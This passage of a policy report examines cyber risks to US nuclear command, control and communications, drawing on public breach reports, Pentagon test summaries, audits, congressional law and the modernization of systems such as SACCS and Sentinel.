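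The NNSA was among the victims. Shaylyn Hynes, a Department of Energy spokeswoman, confirmed to The Hill that the malware had affected the agency's "business networks" (The Hill's *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack*). In *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020), Hynes said investigators had so far found the malware only on those networks, and that it had not affected essential national security functions. This finding was preliminary. The department released it on 18 December, days after the news broke and while the investigation was still under way, and it had a reputation to protect. Even a deeper intrusion would not have put the hackers in the launch network, because the NNSA makes warheads and does not send launch orders.

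Hackers entered the NNSA again in July 2025 through flaws that Microsoft had not yet fully fixed in SharePoint, its program for storing and sharing documents. Nobody had tampered with SharePoint, so this was not strictly a supply-chain attack. Ben Dietderich, the Energy Department's press secretary, said the attacks began to affect the department, including the NNSA, on 18 July and reached a very small number of systems, according to Cyber Daily. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised (Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025)).

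It is less clear who was responsible. Salem (2025), in *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*, reported that Microsoft had named three Chinese groups exploiting the flaws. But Microsoft was describing a campaign against hundreds of organizations and was still investigating other attackers, one of which might have entered the NNSA. The headline therefore goes further than Microsoft did.

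Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, quoting the trade publication CSO Online, says the intruders got into the agency's Kansas City National Security Campus, which produces about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. That makes the case more serious than an ordinary office break-in. The article dates the intrusion to August and suggests Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals were responsible. Eberly's *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility* dates it to July and says the intruders reportedly reached only office systems, not the equipment that runs the factory. The month matters because Microsoft released emergency fixes within days of 18 July, so an August intrusion would mean the plant had been slow to install them.

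An intruder in the plant's office systems might still learn who its suppliers are, which would help someone planning to tamper with a part. *Partners in purpose*, KCNSC's account of a meeting with its suppliers that same July, says that outside companies make 70 percent of the plant's production parts. There is no public evidence that the hackers took supplier records or altered anything.

### Equipment next door

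In July 2022 CNN reported that the FBI had investigated equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on cell towers near American missile fields. Lillis's article, *FBI investigation determined Chinese-made Huawei equipment could disrupt US nuclear arsenal communications*, said the FBI had concluded that the equipment could capture and disrupt restricted military communications, including those of Strategic Command. More than a dozen current and former officials, all anonymous, described the inquiry. They did not establish that anyone had intercepted military data and sent it to China. Huawei denied that its equipment could operate on military frequencies.

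Rojas thought the FBI's conclusion was technically feasible. He told Lillis that a device could pass the regulators' tests and then wait for a trigger before listening on other frequencies. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, was more skeptical. In The War Zone's *Nuclear Experts Question Possible Effects Of Chinese Cell Towers*, he points out that mobile phones work on very different frequencies from the military links they would supposedly jam. Stephen Schwartz, of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, adds that missile crews rely mainly on buried cables, which a cell tower cannot reach. He says a tower might interfere with the backup radio and satellite links, but crews would need those only after losing the cables, most likely in a nuclear war.

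Schwartz's own concern, which is more modest and more believable, is that equipment on the towers could track the phones of airmen and contractors, revealing where they live, when they work and whom they know. A foreign intelligence service could use this information to choose people to recruit or blackmail. Weather and traffic cameras on some of the same towers also recorded military movements, and Lillis reports that people in China were watching the public video streams.

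The government's slow response does not suggest that it saw an immediate danger to launch orders. The region's largest provider, Viaero, had Huawei equipment on about 1,000 towers, and its chief executive said he had learned of the concerns from newspapers. Congress appropriated $1.895 billion in 2020 to help small companies replace Chinese equipment, but none of Huawei's had been removed by October 2022, according to a letter published by the House Oversight Committee (2022). Regulators were more than $3 billion short of what the work would cost, and Congress did not provide the rest until December 2024. The 2022 letter cites CNN, so it does not independently confirm the FBI's conclusion.

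The government moved faster against a cryptocurrency business near F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. In June 2022 MineOne, a company with majority Chinese ownership, bought land within a mile of the base and then installed specialized computers there to mine cryptocurrency. The New York Times reported in October 2023 that Microsoft, which has a data center nearby, had warned the government that the site could be used to gather intelligence. On 13 May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne to remove its equipment within 90 days and sell the land within 120. The White House said the foreign-made equipment could help with surveillance and espionage. It did not accuse the company of spying or say that the equipment had affected the base.

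### Weak controls and difficult attacks

Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, charged in a 2017 Gulf News essay that the United States lacks adequate control over its nuclear suppliers "from design to manufacture to maintenance". He also objected that critical networks use off-the-shelf commercial hardware and software that malware could have infected. He offers no source for this, but the inspector general's audits largely support him, at least for the years they cover. Writing about military procurement in general, Unal and Lewis note that contracts specify digital components in advance, and that these may be obsolete or compromised by the time anyone uses them.

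In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider (2026) calls an attack on the weapons themselves through their components the most dangerous kind of cyber attack and also the most difficult. The attacker would have to infiltrate the suppliers of parts such as semiconductors, which takes many years of planning. The attack is dangerous because one type of chip may be in many different weapons, so a single flaw hidden there on purpose could cause a common-cause failure that disables much of an arsenal at once.

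Her only source for the difficulty is a 2018 Bloomberg story claiming that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on server circuit boards. The story is weak evidence, because Apple, Amazon and the boards' maker all denied it and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. The argument is still convincing without it, because an attacker would have to know years ahead which part would go into which system, alter it without disrupting its normal work, and get it past testing. To choose when the part fails, the attacker would also need a way to signal to it inside an isolated network.

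The military's dependence on commercial chips, which worries Blair, makes some sabotage harder. An adversary who corrupts a popular chip cannot easily control which copies end up in a nuclear system, and because millions are in use, someone else may notice the flaw before the adversary can exploit it. A trusted foundry is better guarded, but an adversary who got inside would know that its products were going to the military.

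Schneider's estimate of many years applies to chips. Compromising software can take less time. SolarWinds later found that the hackers had been in its systems since about January 2019, a little over a year before the malicious update went out. But that update spread over the internet, and a similar one would reach an isolated launch network only if a technician brought it in. Years of preparation may also deter a government less when the target missile will be in service for half a century and receive spare parts throughout.

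Blair and Schneider can both be right, because Blair was writing about the defenders' carelessness and Schneider about the attacker's difficulties. Lax controls make a hidden flaw less likely to be found, but they do not make it easy to build one that works on command. The public record contains no confirmed case of a tampered part in a nuclear command system, but this is less reassuring because the auditors did not find that managers knew who made their critical parts.

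## What have official tests and reviews found?

The Pentagon has tested NC3 for cyber weaknesses repeatedly since at least 2018, but it has published almost none of the results. The most detailed public findings concern other systems, such as weapons still under development and missile defense sites. They help show how the military handles computer security in general, but many of the tests did not examine NC3.

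### The missing test

In January 2013 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, published *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a warning about the whole American military. The board gives the secretary of defense independent advice and does not speak for the Pentagon. Its 24-member task force worked for 18 months and relied on more than 50 briefings from military officers, intelligence officials, companies and laboratories rather than on tests of its own.

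*Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a 2013 Defense Science Board report, concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent who combined cyber attacks with all its other military and intelligence capabilities. Part of the evidence came from red teams, testers who act as an adversary and try to break into a system. In military exercises, small red teams with little time and tools that anyone could download had caused severe disruption. The organizers typically had to restart the exercise without the cyber attack so that the troops could continue training.

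The board sorted attackers into six tiers by skill and resources, and drew a different conclusion about defense for each pair of tiers.

| Tiers | What the attackers can do | What defenders can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Use weaknesses that are already known | Keep them out, if the defenders do their work properly |
| III and IV | Discover new weaknesses and use them | Stop some attacks and limit the damage from others |
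| V and VI | Spend billions of dollars and several years creating weaknesses, even in well-protected systems | No complete defense, so the country must also deter them |

Only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, belonged in the top two tiers. Even they would usually try simple methods first, to avoid revealing their best ones.

The board's example of a weakness created by an attacker is a Soviet operation that began in the late 1970s. Soviet intelligence altered 16 IBM electric typewriters in the American embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad so that they transmitted every keystroke. The typewriters still typed normally, so checking that they worked would not have revealed the change. The United States found out about the operation only because a foreign intelligence service tipped it off.

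The Defense Science Board wrote that the military regularly evaluated the reliability and readiness of nuclear forces, but that nobody had assessed most of the systems from end to end against an attacker in the top two tiers. A 2007 Air Force study had partly addressed the question for land-based missiles. The board's finding concerned missing tests and did not establish that the network was vulnerable. The board advised the secretary of defense to make US Strategic Command responsible for keeping NC3 and the missiles, submarines and bombers available during an attack by such an adversary, including one through suppliers or insiders.

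The board still expected nuclear deterrence to remain viable, but "only because" the few states with top-tier skills had a great deal to lose and the United States was confident that it could identify whoever carried out a devastating attack. That judgment rests on how governments behave and gives little reassurance about an attack that looks like a malfunction.

General Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, answered questions about the report at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2013. He said he was confident in the nuclear command network in part because some of the old system used point-to-point wiring, which made it hard for an outsider to reach. When a senator asked whether Russia and China could protect their own nuclear weapons from a cyber attack, he said he did not know.

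Kehler's statement and the board's finding were consistent. He knew of no serious weakness, and the board had found that nobody had yet looked for one the way a top-tier attacker would. His confidence may have rested on good engineering and years of reliable service, but most of the systems had not undergone the test the board wanted.

### Weapons that were not nuclear networks

In October 2018, the US Government Accountability Office reported that from 2012 to 2017 Pentagon testers routinely found mission-critical cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems then under development. In one case, a team of two got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. In another, the makers had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test.

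GAO staff read the Pentagon's test reports and interviewed officials, but did no hacking themselves. Some officials dismissed the test results as unrealistic. GAO replied that the tests probably understated the problem because they were short and limited.

GAO's "nearly all" finding does not necessarily apply to NC3. GAO studied weapons under development, whereas most of NC3 was already in service. Engineers test a new weapon partly so they can fix it before anyone depends on it. Many of the new weapons also exchanged data over modern networks, while some nuclear links are isolated or use old equipment that few outsiders understand. GAO did not name the systems in its examples, so readers cannot tell whether any had a nuclear role.

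None of this makes fielded nuclear systems safer than the weapons GAO studied. Designers of older equipment had less reason to think about hackers, and isolated equipment can become less isolated over the years. In the same year, DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, examined several systems and networks that were decades old and "widely believed to be safe" from modern attacks. *Cybersecurity*, the office's summary for fiscal year 2018, reports that someone had since added newer technology that was not in the original design or security plan. Testers found that this technology could give an attacker a way in. The office did not say whether any of these systems belonged to NC3.

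The Pentagon's inspector general found more basic lapses in missile defense, a related system. Euronews (2018) reported that auditors examined five of the 104 facilities that manage missile defense systems and technical information during an eight-month investigation. They found unencrypted classified flash drives, unlocked critical servers and unrepaired software flaws dating back to 1990. Five sites are too few to reliably estimate how common such lapses are across all 104, let alone in another network, but the audit shows that people responsible for highly sensitive equipment can neglect simple precautions for decades.

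In May 2026 the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* assessed whether the Air Force had fixed weaknesses that earlier assessments had found in its critical infrastructure. (The Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War.) According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the auditors looked at five installations, and the public version omits the specific weaknesses. A power supply or cooling system at an air base might well support nuclear communications, but the public descriptions of the audit do not mention NC3.

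### What the test office has said about NC3

DOT&E is the best public source on tests of NC3 itself. Congress set up the office's cyber assessment program in fiscal year 2003 to find out whether commands could carry out their missions under cyber attack. The program pays for red teams and analysts, sends commanders detailed classified reports, and publishes a short summary each year.

In 2018 DOT&E took part in classified assessments of NC3 at the request of the Pentagon's chief information officer and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The assessments were meant to establish the state of the network's cyber defenses and find ways to improve them. A year later, DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* added that Strategic Command had also requested the assessments, and that the Pentagon's most senior leaders had been briefed on the results. The office said this had led to "a significant increase in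 focus in this vital area".

That phrase is the closest thing to a public verdict from those years. The results were probably worrying, since senior leaders seldom turn their attention to a system because a test went well. But this is an inference, and leaders might have paid more attention whatever the testers found, because the Pentagon was also preparing an expensive modernization of NC3 at the time.

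The next two summaries, DOT&E's *FY20 Cybersecurity* and its *Cyber Assessment Program* for 2021, list NC3 among the subjects of special assessments but give no findings. They also list two Strategic Command exercises, Global Thunder and Global Lightning, among those the office assessed.

The office's tables also list individual programs that completed operational cybersecurity tests. The 2018 list includes the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network, which Strategic Command uses for planning, and a family of satellite communications terminals. The 2020 list includes the Space Based Infrared System of warning satellites. So testers have examined some parts of the nuclear network separately, though the tables do not give the results.

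Tests of separate parts cannot replace the end-to-end assessment that the Defense Science Board wanted. A tester who examined only the satellites and radars would have missed the faulty chip that caused the false alarms of June 1980.

Such tests are difficult, according to DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2023, because NC3 is a mixture of old and modernized systems and lacks the spare capacity to carry out its mission and support a test at the same time. The modernization program is another obstacle. Commanders are also reluctant to risk a test that could cut off communications with a launch control center, which would be more serious than crashing an office network.

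The office was therefore paying for a detailed virtual copy of some of the older systems. Red teams could use it to try attacks that would be difficult on the real network, and defenders could test new protections and decide where to put sensors. First, someone had to validate the copy by checking that it behaved like the original. Even a good copy reproduces only what its builders know about. It might show what happens when one launch control center transmits out of turn, as in the 2010 outage in Wyoming, but it would not reveal that a particular circuit card was loose or that a supplier had altered a chip.

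The latest account, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), is more encouraging. It describes continuing assessments of NC3 "sensing and monitoring capabilities" and special assessments of other NC3 capabilities. The quoted phrase could refer to missile warning, but elsewhere in the chapter "sensors" usually means tools that watch a computer network for intruders. During the exercise Global Thunder 2025, testers saw "measurable improvements" in Strategic Command's cyber defenses. The command had become better at combining sensor data from several NC3 networks to decide whether its missions were at risk.

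This result, about detecting intruders, is the most specific one on NC3 that the office has published in these summaries. Detection is valuable because a crew that cannot tell a fault from an attack may waste time on the wrong problem. But the office did not publish the measurements behind the improvement or say whether a red team had disrupted a warning or an order.

### How good are the testers?

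In 2019 DOT&E wrote that most of its red teams, which imitate attackers in tests, worked at or below the level of a moderate threat, and that none could routinely work at the level of an advanced state. Their tests could therefore miss weaknesses that such a state would find. The skills of several certified teams had declined so far that the office could no longer use those teams effectively. Experienced members were leaving, some for better-paid commercial jobs, and those who stayed had more work than they could handle.

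Invented figures show how much this matters when a red team finds nothing. Suppose there is an even chance that a system contains an ordinary but serious flaw, and that the team would find such a flaw 80 percent of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance that the flaw is there can be calculated by dividing the probability of a missed flaw by the total probability of a clean result:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

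The clean result has cut the risk from 50 percent to 17 percent. Now suppose that the possible flaw is one that a foreign intelligence service spent years hiding, and that the same team would find it only 5 percent of the time:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 0.49

The risk has barely changed. If a moderately skilled team tests a system and finds no weaknesses, that is good evidence that the system can resist less capable attackers, but almost no evidence that it can resist the most capable ones, who matter most for nuclear forces.

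Exercise rules also shield defenders from realistic cyber attacks. Organizers seldom allow such attacks because they could ruin a costly exercise that has many other purposes. DOT&E warned in 2021 that this gives troops and their leaders "a false sense of confidence". The red teams had too little time on the network, too few tools and unrealistic rules. By the March 2026 report, commands were allowing controlled attacks with minor effects but were still cautious about anything that might interfere with training.

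Cyber defenses across the military show signs of progress. In 2023 DOT&E found that most of the commands and services it assessed had effective defenses at the edge of their networks, but that red teams generally succeeded once they got inside. Two years later, red teams were finding it harder both to get in and to stay in. Strategic Command took part in both assessments, but the published summaries do not separate its results from those of the other commands. The change could reflect better defenses, but it could also reflect weaker red teams, for which DOT&E was still requesting more resources.

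In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff. GAO found in June 2026 that the staff cuts limit the office's oversight. The office had promised to continue its main NC3 assessments through fiscal year 2026, at the request of Strategic Command's leaders. It is not yet publicly known whether it had enough people to do them well.

### What Congress is told

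The government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, said that offensive cyber weapons had created "new challenges and potential vulnerabilities" for NC3, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DOD revised nuclear strategy includes tougher cyber defenses* (2018). The review gave this general warning as a reason to spend money on defenses, not as the result of a test.

Congress had already ordered something closer to the Defense Science Board's missing assessment. Section 499 of title 10 of the US Code, as published by FindLaw, requires the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to jointly assess the cyber resilience of the nuclear command system at least once a year. They must judge whether the system could keep working through a cyber attack by Russia, China or any other threat they identify, and recommend ways to address their concerns.

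Each commander must also state how confident they are that the nuclear deterrent could carry out its mission against a "top tier cyber threat", and describe their method and the technical basis for their conclusions. The report goes through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a Pentagon oversight council to the secretary of defense, who must send it to the defense committees of Congress within 90 days.

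The requirement for a technical basis makes it harder for a commander to offer a simple assurance, but the law does not prescribe a red-team test or any other method. The head of Strategic Command is also judging a system he or she is responsible for. Cyber Command's involvement helps because its commander has different expertise and less reason to defend the nuclear network, although both commanders are serving officers in the same department.

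The same law requires officials to brief the armed services committees every quarter on any intrusion or anomaly in NC3, and on any theft of NC3 design information from contractors' networks. An intrusion is a malicious, unauthorized incident that breaks a system's security, while an anomaly can be merely suspicious. If nothing happened, officials must tell the committees that.

If officials comply with the reporting requirements, some members of Congress know whether anyone has ever been caught inside an American nuclear command network, but the public does not. No break-in has been publicly confirmed, which is consistent with either years of empty quarterly notices or several serious briefings that stayed secret. The requirements expire at the end of 2032, when much of the new NC3 equipment may only recently have entered service.

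Section 1512 of the defense act for fiscal year 2024 adds a requirement for a plan to defend NC3 against cyber attack. The plan addresses a gap that annual assessments can leave, where commanders could report the same weakness every year without anyone being responsible for fixing it. The requirement means the Pentagon has to organize a defense, but a plan alone does not show whether that defense works.

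### The inspector general's closed files

On 25 June 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general completed its *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025). The report is classified, and the office has not released even a redacted version. Its full title ends with the words "Following a Nuclear Attack", so it was probably mainly about whether the network could survive physical destruction. It might also cover cyber attacks, but nothing in the title suggests that it does.

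On 12 January 2026 the Department of War's inspector general announced a second project, the *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026). The audit aims to assess how effectively the Pentagon has reduced cybersecurity risks in "high-risk" NC3 systems. The inspector general had apparently published no report from it by early December 2026.

The announcement's wording suggests that someone has already ranked NC3 systems by risk and put some in the highest group. Those systems may not be easy to break into, since a system can also be high-risk because its failure would be catastrophic. Auditors usually check whether officials did what they were supposed to do. They may find that a known weakness has gone unrepaired for years, as they did in missile defense, but they are less likely than a red team to find a new one.

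### NATO and Britain

Public evidence from outside the United States consists mostly of studies by policy institutes. In 2020, Chatham House published one on the cyber resilience of NATO's command, control and communications. The study was based on public documents and expert opinion, and involved no testing. It covered nuclear systems, but much of its evidence was American, including the inspector general's work on missile defense.

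A purely national review could miss risks that arise within NATO. The alliance depends heavily on equipment that its members buy, own and protect separately, and only three of them have nuclear weapons of their own. A careful government may therefore share information with a less careful one. Chatham House makes a reasonable case that this creates more places to attack, but it cannot show how often attacks have succeeded or which allied systems carry nuclear messages.

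In November 2015 Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, cited the American board's report when he called on the government to assure Parliament that the Trident nuclear system had undergone an end-to-end assessment against cyber attack. The government did not publish such an assessment.

*Hacking UK Trident*, a 2017 paper by Stanislav Abaimov and Paul Ingram for the think tank BASIC, used public information about the Trident submarines, their missiles and known cyber attacks to work out where an intruder might get in. It concluded that a successful attack could disable the submarines or, in the worst case, contribute to a nuclear exchange. Abaimov and Ingram had no access to a submarine, so their study can identify parts of the system that deserve testing but cannot establish that any of them has a usable weakness.

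The British government says that the deterrent is safe and secure, that it is protected against cyber threats, and that a submarine on patrol is isolated from outside networks, but it does not discuss the protections in detail. Isolation helps prevent a hacker from breaking into a submerged submarine over the internet. It offers less protection against malicious code planted before the submarine left port, which was BASIC's main concern. The government may well have protections against that too, but Britain has no public equivalent of DOT&E's yearly summaries to show whether anyone has tested them.

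### The limits of an outsider's judgment

There are good reasons to keep most of these results secret. A list of weaknesses in NC3 would show an attacker where to start, and even a list of fixes would reveal what used to be wrong. Announcing that one system had passed every test might encourage an attacker to try another system.

As a result, outsiders cannot tell a good system from a bad one. For example, when DOT&E reports a measurable improvement, it does not give the starting point. In a hypothetical case, one command might cut its serious weaknesses from 100 to 80 and another from five to four. Both would have improved by 20 percent, but the first would still be in serious trouble.

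The published facts may also be a skewed sample. Officials can truthfully release an encouraging finding from an exercise while keeping a discouraging one classified. The opposite bias exists too, because auditors look for failures, and a test office that wants more money for red teams has a reason to emphasize the danger.

The public record shows that officials took the threat to NC3 seriously enough to order repeated tests, a yearly report to Congress and a new audit. It does not show whether anyone has carried out the full end-to-end test that the Defense Science Board found missing in 2013, how many serious weaknesses testers have found since then, or how many of those remain unresolved. Without that information, outsiders have no sound basis for judging whether a capable state could disrupt American nuclear communications.

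## Is old equipment safer than its digital replacements?

Parts of the American nuclear command network are older than the people who operate them, and some officers think their age protects the network from hackers. Attackers cannot reach an isolated computer over the internet, a small program usually has fewer flaws than a large one, and few hackers have practiced on hardware from the 1970s. But old equipment breaks, its makers often stop supporting it, and the people who can repair it retire. The Pentagon is now replacing many of these systems. The replacements should be easier to repair and monitor, but they run more software and use network technology that hackers know well.

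### The case for age

General Kehler told the Senate in 2013 that he was confident in the nuclear network partly because of its old point-to-point wiring. In 2019, Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, who commanded the squadron that runs the Air Force's nuclear message system, told Insinna in *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." An IP address is the number that identifies a computer on a network using the Internet Protocol, the standard way modern computers exchange data.

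Rossi overstated the protection that comes from having no IP address. The usual hacking tools can't reach a computer without one, but someone can still tamper with the hardware, as Soviet intelligence did with IBM typewriters in the 1970s.

Unfamiliar hardware hinders attackers because, as Lindsay argued, they need specialists and somewhere to rehearse. It hinders governments less than it hinders criminals. IBM sold the message system's computer, the Series/1, to ordinary businesses, so a determined state could probably find one to practice on. AI tools can now also help people read unfamiliar code.

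The best official evidence that older equipment is safer concerns warheads, not communications. GAO reported in *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) that officials at the NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, had reviewed older designs such as the W78 and W76-0 and concluded that they generally contain little information technology at risk because they rely on older technology. This is plausible, since an attacker cannot corrupt software that a weapon lacks. But the reviews were preliminary. As of May 2023, the agency had no inventory of the digital systems in its weapons and no official definition of what belonged in one. It had also found that it lacked realistic models of the cyber threats to its weapons.

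The conclusion does not cover every weapon in service. GAO cites the control unit of the B61-12 gravity bomb as an example of information technology in a weapon. The Air Force finished deploying the bomb in Europe in 2025, according to a general's testimony to Congress, *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (Gebara, 2026). NNSA officials expected, or at least thought it possible, that designs entering the stockpile after 2030 would contain more such technology than older ones. MeriTalk quotes Allison Bawden of GAO as saying that diagnostic and maintenance equipment that touches the weapons also needs protection.

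Old warheads also depend on factories that use newer computers. NNSA officials estimated in 2022 that hundreds of thousands of digital systems might control machinery and buildings at the agency's sites, including about 46,000 that help design and make weapon parts at the Kansas City plant. By May 2023, only the Nevada site had divided its most critical group of systems into parts, assessed the risks to each and identified remedies.

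HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* repeats GAO's June 2023 text on a page dated 7 December 2025, so readers could easily mistake the agency's "early stages" finding for news from that month.

### The floppy disks

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) is the Air Force network that sends Emergency Action Messages to missile, bomber and tanker units. *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (GAO, May 2016) reported that SACCS ran on a Series/1 computer and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. Its programs were in assembly language, which is hard to maintain and typically works only on the make of computer it was written for. A Pentagon spokeswoman gave the standard defense of such equipment, saying the system remained in use "because, in short, it still works," according to International Business Times.

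The Air Force planned to replace the disks by September 2017 but did not finish until June 2019. Rossi would describe the new storage only as solid-state and highly secure. The change removed a storage medium that was becoming hard to support, but Insinna found technicians still repairing SACCS's decades-old electronics that October, sometimes spending hours at a microscope to replace a copper wire in a circuit board.

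Because the computer was built for floppy disks, engineers probably had to add an adapter that makes the new storage work like a floppy drive, though the Air Force has not described one. Such adapters keep old equipment running, but each is a new component that the original designers never considered. The obsolete disks also made it slightly harder to bring in a file from an ordinary computer. Whether the new storage is easier or harder to tamper with depends on protections that are not public.

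### What age costs

The U.S. Air Force's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, a budget document for fiscal year 2018, calls for a replacement for SACCS because the system might be unable to operate once its spare parts run out. The system could therefore become unavailable without an attack. Scarcity also pushes buyers toward unfamiliar dealers, where counterfeit parts are common.

Expertise is scarce as well. Most of the airmen who maintain SACCS trained on modern networks, so they find the faulty component and hand it to civilian specialists, some of whom have spent more than a decade in the repair shop. Rossi told Insinna that their skill is very hard to replace. Outsiders may find it hard to attack a system that so few people understand, but the Air Force also has trouble checking it, because few colleagues could spot the problem if a specialist made a mistake or turned disloyal.

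The programmers who wrote the original code also had little reason to expect hackers. Modern designers try to make a system verify that a file or connected device is genuine, but a program from the 1970s may accept whatever reaches it because its programmers assumed that only authorized people could get near it.

SACCS also changes more than its reputation suggests. Air Force programmers constantly update its software, mostly the parts that launch crews and other users see, and rewrite old code to make it easier to maintain. This work is sensible, but it regularly introduces new code into an isolated system, so a computer that may be 40 years old can be running some software that is only a few months old.

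Replacing the whole system has taken much longer than replacing the disks. GAO reported in 2016 that the Pentagon was starting a $60 million replacement, due in fiscal year 2020. In March 2024, the Air Force was still developing it and working to reduce its technical risks, according to HigherGov's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, a summary of the Air Force's budget request that month. The research budget that covers the replacement and other work came to about $125 million from 2016 to 2023.

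### What modernization adds

Gebara told Congress in April 2026 that NC3 consists of over 150 systems, about three-quarters of them under the Department of the Air Force. The Congressional Research Service estimated 250, and neither source explains how it counted them. Modernization changes these systems in different ways, and a change that fixes one weakness can introduce another.

The most common change in digital replacements is that they use more software. Software can check every message for errors or warn an operator that a component is about to fail, which old circuits cannot do. Engineers can also correct a program without replacing the machine. But more code generally means more mistakes. If programmers left one serious flaw in every 10,000 lines, a hypothetical rate, a program of 50,000 lines would have five and a program of five million would have 500. Most of the 500 might be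 useless to an attacker, but defenders would have to identify the ones an attacker could use.

SACCS is also due to adopt the Internet Protocol. It now uses time-division multiplexing, which gives each sender a fixed time slot on a line. The Internet Protocol divides a message into labeled packets that equipment can forward by different routes, so a message may still arrive when one link fails. A private network can use the protocol without connecting to the public internet. The Air Force could buy standard equipment and hire from a large pool of engineers who understand the protocol, but attackers also understand it and have many tools for finding weaknesses in it.

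The Air Force has described both the absence of the Internet Protocol (IP) and its adoption as good for security. Rossi attributed SACCS's safety to its lack of an IP address, while HigherGov's summary lists better cybersecurity as a reason for switching to IP. These positions are compatible if they refer to different stages of an attack, because the old design makes it harder to get in and the new one should make it easier to notice an intruder and repair the damage.

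Remote monitoring is meant to detect intruders. HigherGov describes plans for teams that would watch the new message network for attacks. The Air Force article *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home* (Oakes) also describes a planned center for round-the-clock network defense. Such monitoring could have helped crews in Wyoming in 2010, when they could not tell a loose circuit card from a break-in. But a monitoring center needs a connection to everything it watches, which makes it an attractive target. The SolarWinds hackers got in through this kind of monitoring program.

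The Pentagon moved in 2025 from Milstar, a satellite system dating from the 1980s, to the newer Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, according to Gebara. Another generation will follow. Newer satellites reduce the risk that one will wear out before its successor is ready, but they also serve conventional forces and allies, so a single fault or attack can affect several missions.

Commercial circuits already carried part of the missile warning from Greenland in 1961. Commercial technology inside the military system is newer, and it brings many components from outside suppliers and frequent updates. Oakes reports that SACCS will use commercial systems but does not identify them. Rossi, who had praised the old system's isolation, told Oakes it was "dangerous to assume" that the Air Force could operate the new systems as it operates the present one.

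Public evidence is thinnest on cloud processing, in which programs run in large data centers that many users share. A warning system that used several data centers could keep working if one lost power. But a fault in the software that manages them might stop every copy of the system at once, and if a company ran the service, the military would have to trust its administrators. Those risks might be acceptable for planning or analyzing sensor data, but they would be much less acceptable for launch orders, which have to get through after an attack has cut power and telephone lines.

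Gebara assured Congress that the Air Force was protecting its new digital infrastructure with "advanced cybersecurity programs", but his testimony included no test results.

### Sentinel

Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman III, comes with an entirely new command network. The Air Force must replace more than 600 Minuteman facilities in five states, according to GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (18 February 2026). It first planned to refurbish the old silos but has since decided to build new ones. Most of the Sentinel figures below come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Restructure to Bring 'More Capability Faster,' Top Commanders Say*.

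| | Minuteman III | Sentinel, as planned in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Silos | 450 | 450, newly built |
| Launch control centers | 45 | 24 |
| Cable between sites | Copper | About 5,000 miles of optical fiber |
| Entry into service | 1970 | Early 2030s |
| Likely end of service | About 2050 | About 2100 |

The network will also include three wing command centers, one at each missile base. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported that the Air Force planned to start laying the fiber in 2027. Army Recognition's *U.S. Plans $2 Billion Underground Network for New LGM-35A Sentinel ICBM* (2026) puts the cost of the hardened underground links at $2 billion.

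Fiber removes at least one old weakness because it carries light and cannot conduct the kind of stray electrical pulse that engineers suspected of shutting down ten missiles at Malmstrom in 1967. The equipment at each end is still electronic, though, and needs its own protection. It is less clear whether Sentinel will prevent a repeat of the 2010 outage in Wyoming. That depends on how the new centers share the fiber and how quickly the network can cut off a faulty center, and the Air Force has not published those details.

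Cutting the number of launch control centers from 45 to 24 leaves fewer sites to guard and fewer sets of computers to update. It also raises the average number of silos per center from ten to about 19, so losing a center would matter more unless another could take over its missiles at once. If all 24 run the same software, a single flaw could affect all of them, but identical old computers carry the same risk.

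The software is also late. GAO wrote in February 2026 that progress remained slower than expected and that program officials doubted whether the main contractor could finish on time. The Air Force and the contractor had not settled the software's design or the metrics for tracking its development. Because the design is unfinished, engineers can still build in protections that would be expensive to add later. But a program years behind schedule is also under pressure to postpone work the missile does not need in order to fly, such as security testing.

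Accounts differ on whether work on Sentinel's command network stopped during the program's reorganization, which followed a large cost overrun in 2024. Defense One's *Air Force has halted work on parts of its ICBM program* (2025) reported in February 2025 that work on the command and launch segment was on hold because of "evolving" requirements. A year later, the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* stated that technical work on the command and launch systems had continued throughout. Perhaps the halt covered only some contracts, or the work resumed soon afterwards. Either way, the requirements for the part of Sentinel most exposed to cyber attack were still changing in 2025.

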